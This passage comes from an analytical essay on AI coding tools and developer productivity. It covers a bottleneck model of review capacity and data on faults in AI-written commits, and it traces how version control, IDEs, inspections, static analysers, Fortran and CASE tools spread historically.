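Demirer and colleagues use a less extreme version of this idea. At each level, the work that arrives from below combines with human effort, such as checking, coordinating and deciding. If AI multiplies the incoming work by A and human effort stays the same, the output of that level grows by this factor:

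output factor = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the level's output depends on the incoming work. If θ is 0.5, a 1% increase in code initially raises output by about 0.5%. The elasticity σ measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. When σ is 0, extra code cannot replace any effort, as in the shop. When σ is 1 or more, enough code can make up for any shortage of review.

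If σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.5, then ρ = −0.75 ÷ 0.25 = −3. If AI doubles the amount of code, A^ρ is 2^−3, or 0.125. The bracket is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, so output rises by 21%. If the amount of code grows without limit, A^ρ approaches zero, the bracket approaches 0.5, and the result approaches 1.26, a 26% increase in output.

The limit depends heavily on σ, as these results for θ = 0.5 show:

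| Elasticity σ | Output if code doubles | Output if code is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +21% | +26% |
| 0.5 | +33% | +100% |
| 0.75 | +39% | +700% |
| 1 | +41% | no limit |

The middle column varies much less than the last one. A firm that doubles its code and sees a gain of about 30% has therefore learned little about how large the gain could become.

To estimate the two values, Demirer and colleagues used the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. The best fit was σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, a higher weight than in the worked example. At a single level, these values give 43% more output from twice the code and 59% more from unlimited code. The rise shrinks at each further level. Starting from the 228% increase in lines, the model predicts increases of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36%), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in projects (14%) and 9% in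 releases (10%). With the same values, even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9% if AI helped with nothing else.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the model has two adjustable values and only five results to match. It also starts from the increase in lines, the least reliable number in the study. GitHub Pro's users changed 179% more lines without any AI. If autocomplete increased lines by far less than 228%, the drop from lines to files would be less steep, and the true σ and the limit would both be higher. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and the values suggestive.

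Chen and Stratton's results provide a rough check from separate data. Agents raised pull requests by 23% at the firms in their study. With σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.5, that would raise finished work by about 9%, which the study could have missed because it could rule out only increases of 12% or more. The formula holds human effort fixed, but in Chen and Stratton's model, each change takes more effort to review if AI-written changes contain more faults. A team with 40 hours a week for review can check 40 changes at an hour each, but only 33 at an hour and 12 minutes.

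Output can also rise because people work more hours. Scientific American described a report by Multitudes, a New Zealand company that helps firms monitor software work, which covered more than 500 developers. On average, the engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests, and their commits outside normal hours rose by 19.6%. A rise in weekly commits or pull requests doesn't show whether developers produced more per hour or worked longer.

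### When the limit lifts

The limit exists because the formula holds human effort fixed. If AI doubled both the amount of code and reviewers' capacity, output would double. If code were unlimited, output would grow in proportion to review capacity, so doubling that capacity would raise output to 2 × 1.26, or about 2.5 times its starting level.

Tools that help people review faster therefore raise the limit but do not remove it. The limit disappears only when AI's work needs no human check and the later steps are automated too. A company that dropped human review would still have to decide what to build, test it with customers and persuade people to use it.

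Agents have already shifted the bottleneck somewhat. Supervised agents raised the number of files changed by 187%, far more than the 59% maximum in the fitted model for unlimited code alone. Agents that work alone had a larger effect on pull requests (72%) than on commits (34%), as expected from tools that prepare the whole pull request. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents help directly at the higher levels, and they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if later tools automate more of them. Busy spells could explain part of the excess over the model, as they did for Docker, but Docker's rise in files was only 68%.

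### The faults that remain

How much human review a company can safely drop depends partly on the faults that AI-written code leaves behind. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* covers about 302,600 commits marked as made with an AI tool, from 6,299 public projects with at least 100 stars. The researchers ran static analysers on the code immediately before and after each commit. They attributed an issue to AI if it appeared only after the commit, on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the issue was still in the project's newest version.

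About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without breaking it. Another 6% could make a program fail, and 4.7% were possible security weaknesses. In one case, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant in Intel's software for its depth cameras but never defined the constant. The program crashed when it reached that line, and a maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

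Of the issues the researchers could follow, 22.7% were still there in the newest version, as were 22.8% of those more than nine months old. Developers seem to fix many issues fairly soon, or remove them while rewriting the code, and leave the rest alone.

AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added more correctness faults than they removed. They also added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. These counts may make AI look better than it is, because an issue counts as introduced only if it is on a changed line, but counts as fixed whenever it disappears.

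People also leave faults in code, and the study has no human comparison group, so the 22.7% cannot show whether AI makes upkeep harder than it used to be. The researchers say, reasonably, that they could not build a reliable comparison group because many unmarked commits contain AI-written code. At Google, where logs distinguish AI-written from human-written code, the AI-written code had slightly fewer warnings about correctness and safety.

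Static analysers also raise false alarms. Two of the researchers checked 99 of the issues by hand and judged about 86% to be real. There were about 17 issues per affected commit. One missing definition can probably trigger a warning everywhere the code uses it, so the number of separate mistakes may be much smaller than 484,366.

Even so, more commits mean more upkeep if the rate of faults stays the same. The study's totals imply about 0.35 surviving issues per AI commit. A team that makes 40 such commits a week would leave about 14 issues behind, and one that makes 80 would leave about 28, most of them minor. Finding and fixing the serious ones takes time from the people who also review new code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* cites a study by He, Miller and colleagues that fits this concern. After 807 GitHub projects adopted Cursor, their pace of development rose only temporarily, but their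 code became more complex and stayed that way.

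## How IDEs and version control spread

Researchers can track AI's effect through commits and pull requests only because nearly every professional programmer already uses version control. Most also use an IDE. Both tools took decades to become common. Bell Labs had a working version control system by about 1973, yet in 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky still thought the first thing to ask about a software team was whether it used version control.

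### From locked files to full copies

Marc Rochkind wrote the Bell Labs system, SCCS, to solve problems he described in *The Source Code Control System* (Rochkind, 1975). Customers ran one version of a program, testers had another, and programmers were working on a third. A fix to one version sometimes never reached the others. When a customer reported a fault, it was hard to work out which version the customer had, let alone what had changed in it.

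SCCS kept all the versions of a file together as a chain of changes called deltas. If version 1.1 of a file has 100 lines, the next change inserts ten, and the one after that deletes four, SCCS stores 110 lines, with markers showing which change inserted or deleted each group. To produce version 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3, it reads the stored lines once and keeps 100, 110 or 106 of them. SCCS also recorded who made each change and when, and required a reason. Programmers sometimes wrote "Tried again", but Rochkind preferred reasons such as "Trouble Report 5576; change SUM header".

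The scheme was useful only if the stored history fit on the disks. On the largest project using the original version, with about 100 programmers and 2,964 files, the complete history took 37% more space than the latest versions alone.

SCCS had a drawback that took longer to remove. A programmer who fetched a file in order to change it locked everyone else out of changing it until she had recorded her delta, which could take days or even weeks. (Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, had a different complaint, and called SCCS "the source motel! Programs check in and never check out!" Rochkind later asked him what he meant, and reported the answer on the mailing list of TUHS, a society for the history of Unix. SCCS put binary data in its files, so ordinary text tools could not work on them.)

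Walter Tichy of Purdue University wrote the next widely used system, RCS, which came out in 1982. As Tichy explained in *RCS*, it automatically stored, retrieved, logged and identified versions. It kept the newest version whole and rebuilt older ones by working backwards from it, so retrieving the newest version, the most common request, was quick. RCS still normally locked files, and its users had to share a machine or at least a file system.

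CVS appeared in 1986 as a front end to RCS and did away with compulsory locks. When two developers edit the same file, CVS combines their changes, and a person has to step in only if both changed the same lines. Later versions worked over a network and kept the files on a central server, as did Subversion, which replaced CVS in the 2000s. Subversion also recorded a change to several files as a single unit, so a broken connection could not leave half of it on the server.

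Centralized version control needs a central server that is running and within reach. Stack Overflow's article *Beyond Git* (2023) quotes one of the company's engineers, whose two main complaints about Subversion were that he could not commit without a connection and that branches were cumbersome. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, released Git in April 2005. It gives every developer a full copy of the project's history, so they can commit offline and share the commits later. Lecture notes from Old Dominion University attribute the change of design partly to cheaper storage, which made it reasonable to keep many versions on each developer's machine. Mercurial, which also gives each developer a full copy, came out the same year.

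GitHub opened in 2008 and removed the remaining chore of running a server for the shared copy. It also gave projects a web page where strangers could propose changes without permission to edit the code directly.

| System | Date | Obstacle removed | Obstacle that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCCS | about 1973 | separate copies of every version | locked files, one machine |
| RCS | 1982 | slow access to the newest version | locked files, one machine |
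| CVS | 1986 | locked files, later the single machine | central server |
| Subversion | 2004 | partly recorded changes | central server |
| Git, Mercurial | 2005 | need for a constant connection | finding a home for the shared copy |
| GitHub | 2008 | running one's own server | none of those above |

Locking is still used because it suits files that can't be merged. If two artists edit the same 3D model, no program can sensibly combine their work. Video game studios have many such files, some of them hundreds of megabytes, and artists and designers have to manage them alongside programmers. Many studios therefore use Perforce, a paid system with a central server and file locks, and some people in the industry consider it the standard.

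### How many developers used version control

In August 2000 Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft programmer, published *The Joel Test* on his website, Joel on Software. It consisted of twelve yes-or-no questions for judging a software team, and the first was "Do you use source control?", an older name for version control. Spolsky wrote that most software organisations scored two or three out of twelve, but he gave no count, and a team with two points might have earned one of them for source control. We therefore can't tell from the test what share of teams used it, only that an experienced programmer did not take it for granted. Price can't have been the main barrier, since Spolsky recommended CVS, which was free.

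Jeff Atwood, who later founded Stack Overflow with Spolsky, believed that source control was not widespread until 1999. In Coding Horror's *Fifty Years of Software Development*, he cites Microsoft's inclusion of its SourceSafe system in an edition of Visual Studio in 1998, and the free hosting site SourceForge, which brought CVS to a much larger public around 2000. These dates show when version control became easy to get, but teams may have adopted it some years later.

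From 2010 there are surveys, though they asked different people different questions:

| Date | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Forrester, a research firm | Subversion over 60% of the market, Git 2.7% |
| early 2010 | 99 staff at the consultancy Thoughtworks | 85 had used Git, all had used Subversion |
| September 2012 | readers of the site CodeProject | Subversion 43.6%, SourceSafe 19.9%, Git 16.5% |
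| 2014 | users of the Eclipse IDE | main tool: Git 33.3%, Subversion 30.7% |
| 2015 | Stack Overflow survey | Git 69.3%, Subversion 36.9% |
| 2018 | Stack Overflow survey | Git 87–88%, Subversion 16.6% |
| 2022 | Stack Overflow survey | Git 93.9%, Subversion 5.2% |

The two results for 2010 differ so much because they measure different things. The Forrester figure, reported in Linux Today's *Git Is Giving Subversion A Run For Its Money*, is a share of the whole market. Fowler (2010), in *Vcs Survey*, polled his colleagues at a software consultancy, and 65 of the 85 who had used Git rated it the best system or equal best. These colleagues were early adopters, and the market followed them within about five years.

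Old version control systems were slow to disappear. Microsoft abandoned SourceSafe in 2005, but a fifth of respondents to CodeProject's *What Source Code Control systems do you use?* (2012) still used it. Another 6.7% had "a manual system", which presumably means dated copies of folders. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Community Survey 2014 Results* (2014) showed Git ahead of Subversion for the first time in that series, by less than three percentage points.

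Git's reported share jumped from 33.3% in 2014 to 69.3% in 2015 mostly because the two surveys asked different questions. The Eclipse Foundation asked for each person's main tool, while Stack Overflow let people choose several, so its 2015 figures for Git and Subversion add up to more than 100%. For 2018, Welcome to the Jungle's *The History of Git* gives 88.4% for Git and Packt gives 87.2%. They probably differ because Stack Overflow publishes one set of figures for professionals and another for everyone.

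Fewer surveys show how many people used no version control. About 10% of Stack Overflow's respondents used none in 2015, according to InfoQ's *Stack Overflow Survey 2015* (2015). By 2022 the figure was 4.31% overall and 1.38% among professional developers (Stack Overflow, 2022). Of the 3,080 respondents who used none in 2022, only 737 were professionals and 1,058 were still learning to code. If learners made up a similar share of those without version control in 2015, the figure for professionals was already well below 10% that year.

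These figures also cover only people who visited a programming website and filled in its questionnaire in English, and Stack Overflow warned in 2015 that the results were skewed. People who write code as part of another job may have lagged behind. Among research software engineers, who write programs for scientists, 24% used no version control in 2017 and 3% in 2022, according to *Version control tools used for software development*. The drop may be overstated, since the respondents in the two years may have differed, but its direction agrees with the larger survey.

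### Why whole teams adopted it together

Someone can use version control alone, but once a team keeps its main code in a shared repository, nobody can contribute directly without it. Suppose the shop with the postcode fault has six developers, and five of them use Git. The sixth emails her files to a colleague, who has to work out what she changed and enter it himself. The history then credits him with her work. This is annoying enough that the other five will soon insist she use Git.

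A team still has to choose to adopt a tool. Rochkind thought a written specification would not be enough to "sell" SCCS to projects at Bell Labs, so he built a prototype in under three months and let several large projects try it for six months. One adopted it. By autumn 1973 several more wanted it, and by 1975 almost all software projects at his site were using a package of tools that included SCCS. Use lagged behind adoption. The largest project on the original version took about a year to move its code across, and when Rochkind counted, 40% of its files had not changed since the move.

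Employers now do much of the work of spreading these tools. In the 2022 survey, 17% of learners reported using no version control, and Stack Overflow's *Asked and answered* (2022) speculates that they are waiting until their first job. Once hired, they will have little say in whether to use it. Pfleeger's *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (1998) collects several models of how a technology reaches its users, and this case fits the "rule model", in which an organisation imposes the technology on its developers. SourceSafe's arrival inside Visual Studio fits the "vendor model", in which customers rely on a supplier to pick new tools for them.

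There is similar pressure to use the same tool across companies. Ry4an Brase, a Google engineer interviewed for *Beyond Git*, prefers Mercurial for his personal projects but would choose Git for a new company to avoid retraining new hires or arguing with them. Stack Overflow moved from Subversion to Mercurial, mainly because Spolsky's other company offered hosting for it, but later gave in and switched to Git. Two of Mercurial's main developers attribute its defeat largely to the rise of GitHub and to Git's backing from Linux programmers. By 2022, 87% of those who answered Stack Overflow's question about hosting used GitHub for personal projects, compared with 56% at work, so a lot of people now start a job already knowing GitHub.

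The exceptions tend to be organisations large enough to train their own staff. Google and Facebook, which keep enormous amounts of code in single repositories, built their own systems instead of using Git. Brase explained that Git was harder than Mercurial to adapt to that scale because it depends on ordinary files.

### IDEs, from dedicated terminals to free editors

Before IDEs, a programmer wrote code in an editor and ran a separate program, a compiler, to translate it into machine instructions. If the compiler found a mistake, she noted the line number, went back to the editor, found and corrected the line, and compiled again.

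Softlab, a Munich company, developed Maestro I in the mid-1970s, and it is often called the first IDE. It ran on its own terminals, so only an organisation could buy it. Borland's Turbo Pascal, launched in 1983, cost $49.95 and ran on a personal computer, so programmers could buy it themselves. It kept the editor and compiler in memory together, compiled small programs in seconds, and moved the cursor to the error when compilation failed.

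Among later IDEs, Microsoft's Visual Basic (1991) let programmers draw a window by dragging buttons into place and then write the code behind each one. Visual Studio (1997) combined Microsoft's separate languages and tools in one package. JetBrains' IntelliJ IDEA (2001) analyzed the structure of Java code, so it could safely change a name everywhere it appeared. IBM released Eclipse the same year as free, open-source software, with plug-ins that let other companies add features. Visual Studio Code (2015), also free, is a light text editor that gains the abilities of an IDE through extensions.

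Unlike version control, IDEs can spread one developer at a time, because the code they produce is plain text. If one developer uses Visual Studio Code and her colleague uses Vim, a terminal editor from 1991, their commits look the same, so neither has to persuade the other to switch. Buckler, who summarised the 2017 Stack Overflow survey for web developers, had used the plain editor Notepad++ for a decade, Sublime Text for a few months and Atom for a couple of years before he switched to Visual Studio Code. A team that changed version control systems that often would have had to agree on each change and plan the migration. Among the models that Pfleeger collected, individual adoption fits the "on-the-shelf model", which relies on packaging and ease of use.

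Some software is very hard to build without a particular IDE, such as iPhone apps without Apple's Xcode. But for most work, nobody gains much by forcing a colleague to change editors, so people who liked the old ones could keep using them.

### The people who kept plain editors

In 2017 the most popular tools among web developers were a mixture of IDEs and plain editors, as Buckler (2017), in *Web Industry Insights 2017*, reported:

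| IDEs | Use | Plain or extendable editors | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio | 38.8% | Notepad++ | 34.3% |
| IntelliJ | 23.0% | Sublime Text | 31.4% |
| Eclipse | 20.0% | Vim | 27.1% |
| Android Studio | 14.0% | Visual Studio Code | 24.0% |
| PHPStorm | 11.7% | Atom | 20.0% |

People could choose several IDEs, so the table does not show how many used at least one. The share could be as low as 38.8%, if every user of the other four also used Visual Studio. If people had chosen each IDE independently, about 71% would have used at least one. Their choices were not independent, since Java programmers often pick from the same three products, but it seems likely that more than half used an IDE.

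Usage is easier to estimate for 2022, because Stack Overflow reported how many people wanted to start using each editor, both as a count and as a percentage of those who did not yet use it. For Visual Studio Code the figures are 2,011 people and 10.98%, which implies about 18,300 non-users among 70,832 respondents. The other 74% must have used it regularly. The same calculation gives 32% for Visual Studio, 28% each for IntelliJ and Notepad++, 23% for Vim and about 12.5% for Eclipse. The method seems to work, because DevClass (2022) gives the published share for Eclipse as 12.26%, down from 14.93%.

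Vim's share fell only slightly between 2017 and 2022, while Visual Studio Code's tripled, although the 2017 figures cover only web developers. Neovim, a modern descendant of Vim, was the most loved editor in 2022 for the second year running, meaning it had the highest proportion of users who wanted to keep using it. Some Vim and Neovim users avoid IDEs, while others use one all day and open Vim to change a settings file on a remote server. The survey figures don't distinguish between these groups.

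Developers who have an IDE don't necessarily do everything in it. In 2022, 84% of survey respondents used version control from the command line and 54% used it through their code editor, although every major IDE had included version control buttons for years.

Visual Studio Code also made it harder to say what counts as an IDE. It is a text editor with a debugger and some Git buttons, but extensions let it do most of what Eclipse does. If it counts as an IDE, a clear majority of developers use IDEs. If it doesn't, the most widely used IDE in 2022 had a third of developers, and the evidence for a majority is again an estimate.

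### How long it took

Samuel Redwine and William Riddle made the best-known attempt to measure how slowly software technologies spread. At a conference in 1985 they presented case histories of technologies from the 1960s and 1970s, among them Unix, structured programming and automated software environments. They traced each one through six phases:

1. basic research;
2. concept formulation, when people circulate the idea and agree on its outline;
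3. development and extension, when they make a first version and generalise it;
4. improvement inside the group that invented it;
5. improvement by outsiders;
6. popularisation, first to 40% of the community and then to 70%.

Pfleeger reports their finding that a technology took 15 to 20 years to mature enough to be popularised. The average was 17 years from concept formulation, with a range of 11 to 23. These figures exclude the time a technology needs to reach most of its users once popularisation begins.

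Atwood thought that CVS confirmed the estimate "exactly", because it came out in 1986 and reached the mainstream about fifteen years later. But he counted from the third important version control system to mainstream use, rather than to readiness for it. Bell Labs began SCCS in late 1972, so Redwine and Riddle's range would put readiness between about 1983 and 1995. That fits well enough, since RCS and CVS were available in the 1980s and SourceSafe by the mid-1990s. Ordinary use took longer, coming 27 years after work on SCCS began if Atwood's date of 1999 is right.

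Pfleeger cautioned that Redwine and Riddle's study counted products, processes and standards all as "technology", which makes its cases hard to compare. She also pointed out that many technologies suit only some developers, so their spread should be measured among the people who could use them. That matters little for version control, which suits nearly everyone, but more for an IDE built around one language.

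| Tool | Starting point | Majority use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version control of any kind | SCCS, about 1973 | between 1999 (Atwood's opinion) and 2015 (about 90%) | 26–42 |
| Git | 2005 | 2014 or 2015 | 9–10 |
| IDEs of any kind | Turbo Pascal, 1983 | probably by 2017, possibly long before | 34 at most |
| Visual Studio Code | 2015 | between 2017 and 2022 | 2–7 |

The range for version control is wide because nobody surveyed programmers systematically in the 1990s. The true figure is probably nearer 26 years than 42, since 90% of respondents used version control in 2015 and its use must have passed half some years earlier. IDEs are even less well documented. Counting from Maestro, I would add about eight years to the upper limit, though Visual Basic and Eclipse may well have brought IDE use past half of programmers by the early 2000s.

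Git and Visual Studio Code spread several times faster than version control and IDEs as a whole. The computer scientist Marvin Zelkowitz, whose study of NASA Pfleeger describes, distinguished between replacing a tool with a better one for the same job and adopting a kind of tool for the first time. This distinction helps explain the difference in speed. A team that moved from Subversion to Git had to learn new commands but was already used to commits and shared repositories, whereas a team that kept dated folders in 1985 had to change how everyone worked. The internet also helped, because by 2005 anyone could download a new tool within minutes of reading about it.

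### What anyone measured about productivity

Little evidence shows how much time either tool saved. Rochkind measured disk space but not programmers' time. Spolsky argued from experience and wrote that he had never heard of a project that used source control losing a lot of code. The developers interviewed for *Beyond Git* compared how pleasant the systems were to use but did not estimate hours saved.

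Version control would be awkward to test in a trial because it takes a little time every day but saves a lot of time only occasionally. Suppose ten programmers each spend five minutes a day writing commit messages and fetching one another's changes, which is about 18 hours a month for the team. If one of them would otherwise lose a week's work every second month, version control would save an average of 20 hours a month, barely more than it takes. A trial that timed two-hour tasks, as METR's did, would record the minutes spent on commit messages and almost certainly miss the lost week. It would also leave out work that is close to impossible without version control, such as maintaining last year's release while writing next year's.

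The effect of an IDE is easier to test, since one person can use it on some tasks and not on others. Turbo Pascal's users noticed that they waited less for compiles. Even in 2000, Spolsky thought a 15-second compile was long enough for a bored programmer to wander off and lose hours. If a programmer compiled 40 times a day and each wait fell from two minutes to five seconds, she would save at most 77 minutes a day. She would save less if she had been using the waits to think about the next change, and she would probably compile more often once it was so quick. The result also wouldn't tell us much about Visual Studio Code, whose users had fast compilers before they installed it.

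Surveys of developers' opinions are no substitute for measuring how a tool affects their speed. In 2010, 93% of the Thoughtworks staff who had used Subversion approved of it, and 99% of those who had used Git approved of Git. Developers in METR's first trial also approved of their AI tools, but they worked more slowly with them.

Pfleeger described organisations that adopted promising technologies well before anyone had shown that they worked. This sometimes succeeded, but sometimes the organisations invested heavily in products that soon disappeared. In the mid-1990s, Zelkowitz asked professionals to choose from a list of 200 technologies the five that had most affected their work. Of the 44 who replied, 27 chose workstations and personal computers. Version control and IDEs were not among the 11 most common answers.

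## How inspection tools and earlier code generators spread

Version control and IDEs mostly help with the work around programming. Tools that do part of the programmer's job, by finding faults in code or writing it, have spread much less evenly. IBM released Fortran in 1957, and within about a year and a half it was producing most of the instructions on the machines it was designed for. Thirty years later, firms bought tools sold as a way to generate software from diagrams and left many of them unused. Static analysers spread more slowly. Many organisations ran them, but developers often ignored the results.

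### Fagan's inspections

The earliest inspection method to spread widely was a manual procedure. In 1976, Michael Fagan described it in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. IBM teams examined a program's design before coding began, and its code before testing began.

About four people took part in an inspection: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, who preferably came from an unrelated project. Each studied the material alone. They then met, and one of them, usually the coder, talked through every piece of logic and every branch while the others looked for errors. They could not redesign the program or work out repairs in the meeting. The author made the repairs afterwards, and the moderator checked them. If more than 5% of the material had changed, the team inspected all of it again.

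Inspecting code took a lot of time. For operating system code, Fagan allowed an hour of preparation per 125 lines and an hour of meeting per 150 lines. At those rates, four people would spend a total of about 59 hours on 1,000 lines, and the code's author would need about 16 more hours for repairs.

Fagan argued that inspections saved more time than they took, because repairing an error early cost 10 to 100 times less than repairing it late in development. In a study of one operating system component, inspections raised coding productivity by 23%, after counting the time they took. The inspected code also had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code checked with less formal "walk-throughs". People sometimes work harder because someone is studying them, so Fagan also sampled ordinary work after inspections had become routine, and found a gain of 22%.

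Fagan's other case came from the insurer Aetna, where two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements in COBOL, a language for business software. Inspections found 82% of its errors, and no errors turned up in acceptance testing or the first six months of use. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, 25% less than the 62 forecast. But the forecast came from an estimating program, so the size of the reduction depends on how accurate the estimate was. Fagan cautioned that IBM's results could not represent every situation.

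IBM soon offered the inspection method to its customers. Its *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) told each site to judge whether inspections suited it and to adapt the checklists and time estimates. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), Fagan credited the method, by then thirty years old, with better quality, faster delivery and lower costs. He was then president of Michael Fagan Associates, so he was not a neutral judge.

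In 1976 Fagan identified the main threat to inspections, which was that teams under time pressure tended to postpone or skip them. Research in the 1990s found that inspection meetings delayed projects by an average of two weeks. Most companies still have someone other than the author read the code but have dropped the rest of the procedure. According to *Modern Code Review* (2018) by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, the median change at Google has one reviewer, who reads it at her own desk.

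### Static analysers that developers ignored

A program can do some of this reading with much less labor. Stephen Johnson of Bell Labs wrote lint in the late 1970s to look for suspicious code in C programs. C compilers of the time translated each file separately, so they could miss errors such as a call that passed three values to a function in another file that took only two. Lint compared the files and could catch the mismatch. It also reported unused variables and code that might fail on another type of computer.

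Lint was a separate program, so programmers had to remember to run it and then sort real faults from harmless oddities. Compilers later took over many of its checks, which then reached far more people because no one had to remember an extra step.

Commercial analysers of the 2000s traced longer paths through a program and found more serious faults, but false alarms remained a problem. Engineers at Coverity, which sold one of the best-known analysers, wrote in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) that once more than about 30% of the reports were false, people started to ignore the tool, including its correct reports.

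Developers gave similar reasons in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013). All 20 developers interviewed thought the tools were beneficial, but they were put off by false alarms, the way the tools presented warnings, and having to interrupt their work to use them. Twenty interviews can't show how common each complaint was, but they do show that thinking a tool is beneficial doesn't mean a developer will use it.

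Google's early experience puts numbers on this. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) recounts several attempts to get engineers to act on warnings from FindBugs, a free analyser for Java. A separate web page listing the warnings failed because engineers had to leave their normal work to look at it. In May 2009 the company held a special week for dealing with them, and hundreds of engineers joined in:

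| Stage | Warnings | Share of all warnings |
|---|---|---|
| FindBugs reported | 9,473 | 100% |
| Engineers reviewed | 3,954 | 42% |
| Engineers filed as bugs | 1,746 | 18% |
| Engineers fixed | 640 | 7% |

A count of companies using static analysis in 2009 would have included Google, even though its engineers had fixed only one warning in fifteen after a company-wide push. Many of the other warnings may not have been worth fixing, since code that has run for years usually has few serious faults left.

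### What raised their use

Google then began showing the warnings when engineers were already making decisions. Some became compiler errors, which stop a program from building, and others appeared as code review comments through a system called Tricorder. When Google surveyed its developers, they judged 74% of issues raised at compile time to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the main codebase.

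Tricorder also required each analyser to keep false alarms below 10% of its warnings. Google counted a warning as effectively false if the developer saw it and chose to do nothing, even if the analyser was technically right. An analyser's writers could lose their place in the system if it annoyed people too often. By 2018 Tricorder checked about 50,000 changes a day, and more than 5,000 times a day a reviewer clicked a button asking the author to fix a warning. The clicks understate the effect because authors also fixed some warnings without being asked.

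*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways the company used its analyser, Infer. At first Infer ran overnight and produced lists of faults, and developers fixed almost none of them. When Facebook had Infer comment on each change during review, developers fixed over 70% of the faults it reported, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same. Developers still remember how their code works while a change is under review, but they have to stop and recall it to fix a fault in code from last month.

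IDEs went further by marking suspicious code as the developer typed. The analysers that people came to use every day were the ones that ran automatically.

### How Fortran took over

Fortran is the clearest case of a program taking over most of the writing of code. Before 1954, programmers wrote almost everything in machine code or in assembly language, which corresponds to it nearly one for one. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), John Backus recalled that programmers saw their work as a creative art and were convinced that nobody could automate efficient programming.

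Backus led the Fortran project at IBM, and when he and his colleagues toured customers in 1954 and 1955, most listeners doubted them, especially on efficiency. The listeners had good reasons, because the "automatic programming" systems of the day slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. Some promoters had also credited their systems with almost human understanding, when the systems did clerical tasks and did them clumsily.

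It still made economic sense to try. A computing centre's programmers cost at least as much as its computer, and debugging took a quarter to a half of the computer's time. If a centre spent $100 on programmers and $100 on its computer, and used the computer for debugging half the time, programming and debugging accounted for $150 of the $200.

The IBM 704 made it harder for Fortran's compiler to compete with hand-written code. Earlier systems had spent most of their time simulating arithmetic that the hardware lacked, which hid their other inefficiencies. The 704 did that arithmetic in hardware, about ten times as fast, so any other inefficiency would be noticeable. Backus believed programmers might reject Fortran if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. He treated the language as the easy part and put most of the effort into the compiler.

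For example, suppose a table has 20 rows and the computer stores it column by column. To find the position of the entry in row 3 of column 7, a simple compiler multiplies 7 by 20 and adds 3. A good programmer stepping along row 3 would skip the multiplication and add 20 to the previous position each time. Fortran's compiler analysed the loops in a program to work out when it could do the same, and its output sometimes surprised the people who had built it.

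In 1954 the Fortran team expected to finish its compiler in about six months, but the compiler reached customers in April 1957, after 18 man-years of work. In its first report, the team promised that Fortran would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", which Backus later called hopelessly optimistic. The compiler was weak at catching users' mistakes, and it was slow. Backus and Heising (1964) noted that the 704 needed about a minute to translate a program consisting of the single word "STOP".

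Fortran use grew quickly. Backus (1958) reported in *Automatic Programming* on an April 1958 survey of 26 sites with an IBM 704. Over half used Fortran for more than half of their problems, and almost all used it for some. By that autumn about 60 sites could run it, and usage reports suggested it was producing more than half of their machine instructions.

Users found that Fortran programs ran about as fast as hand-coded ones. IBM's Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and kept careful cost records, found that each working instruction cost about a quarter as much with Fortran as with hand coding. Backus and twelve colleagues (1957) had hoped to save even more, by cutting coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what they had been.

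These are an IBM manager's figures for an IBM product, and the majority is an estimate from users' reports. It also counts machine instructions, and Fortran's share of those was much larger than its share of the lines programmers wrote, because one Fortran statement produced seven instructions on average. If a site ran 1,400 instructions, half of them from Fortran, its programmers had written 700 lines of hand code and 100 Fortran statements, so Fortran made up only 12.5% of the lines they wrote. If the Service Bureau's costs were typical, about 80% of programming spending still went on the hand-coded half.

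### The tools that were meant to come next

By the 1980s programmers were writing mainly in languages like Fortran and COBOL, and vendors offered two ways to move up again.

"Fourth-generation" languages let the user describe a result and left the steps to the computer. A clerk could list all customers in Leeds who owed more than £100, sorted by amount, with a line or two of code. The same task might have taken a page of COBOL. The consultant James Martin titled his 1982 book on such tools *Application Development Without Programmers*.

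Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) covered more of the work. A developer drew diagrams of the data and processes a business needed. The tool checked the diagrams for consistency, and "integrated" products also generated code from them. Software was in demand and skilled developers were scarce, so it made sense to buy tools that could replace some of their labour.

Neither fourth-generation languages (4GLs) nor CASE tools replaced ordinary programming. In the mid-1980s, the market research firm INPUT subtitled its *Fourth Generation Languages Update* "Potential Unrealized" and included a section on misuse, though its *Market Analysis* called the sales forecast for these languages attractive. MacDonell (1993, *Software Development, CASE Tools and 4GLs*) surveyed about 750 organisations in New Zealand and found that many had these tools, but COBOL and its contemporaries remained in widespread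 use.

CASE did worse. Kemerer (1992), in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, cited a study of what had happened to CASE tools and techniques one year after their introduction:

- 70% were never used;
- 25% were in use by only one group;
- 5% were in wide use, though not to capacity.

Another survey Kemerer cited found that only 24% of 63 leading organisations used CASE at all. He reported these results briefly from other people's work, and they don't all measure the same thing, but they suggest that CASE use was limited.

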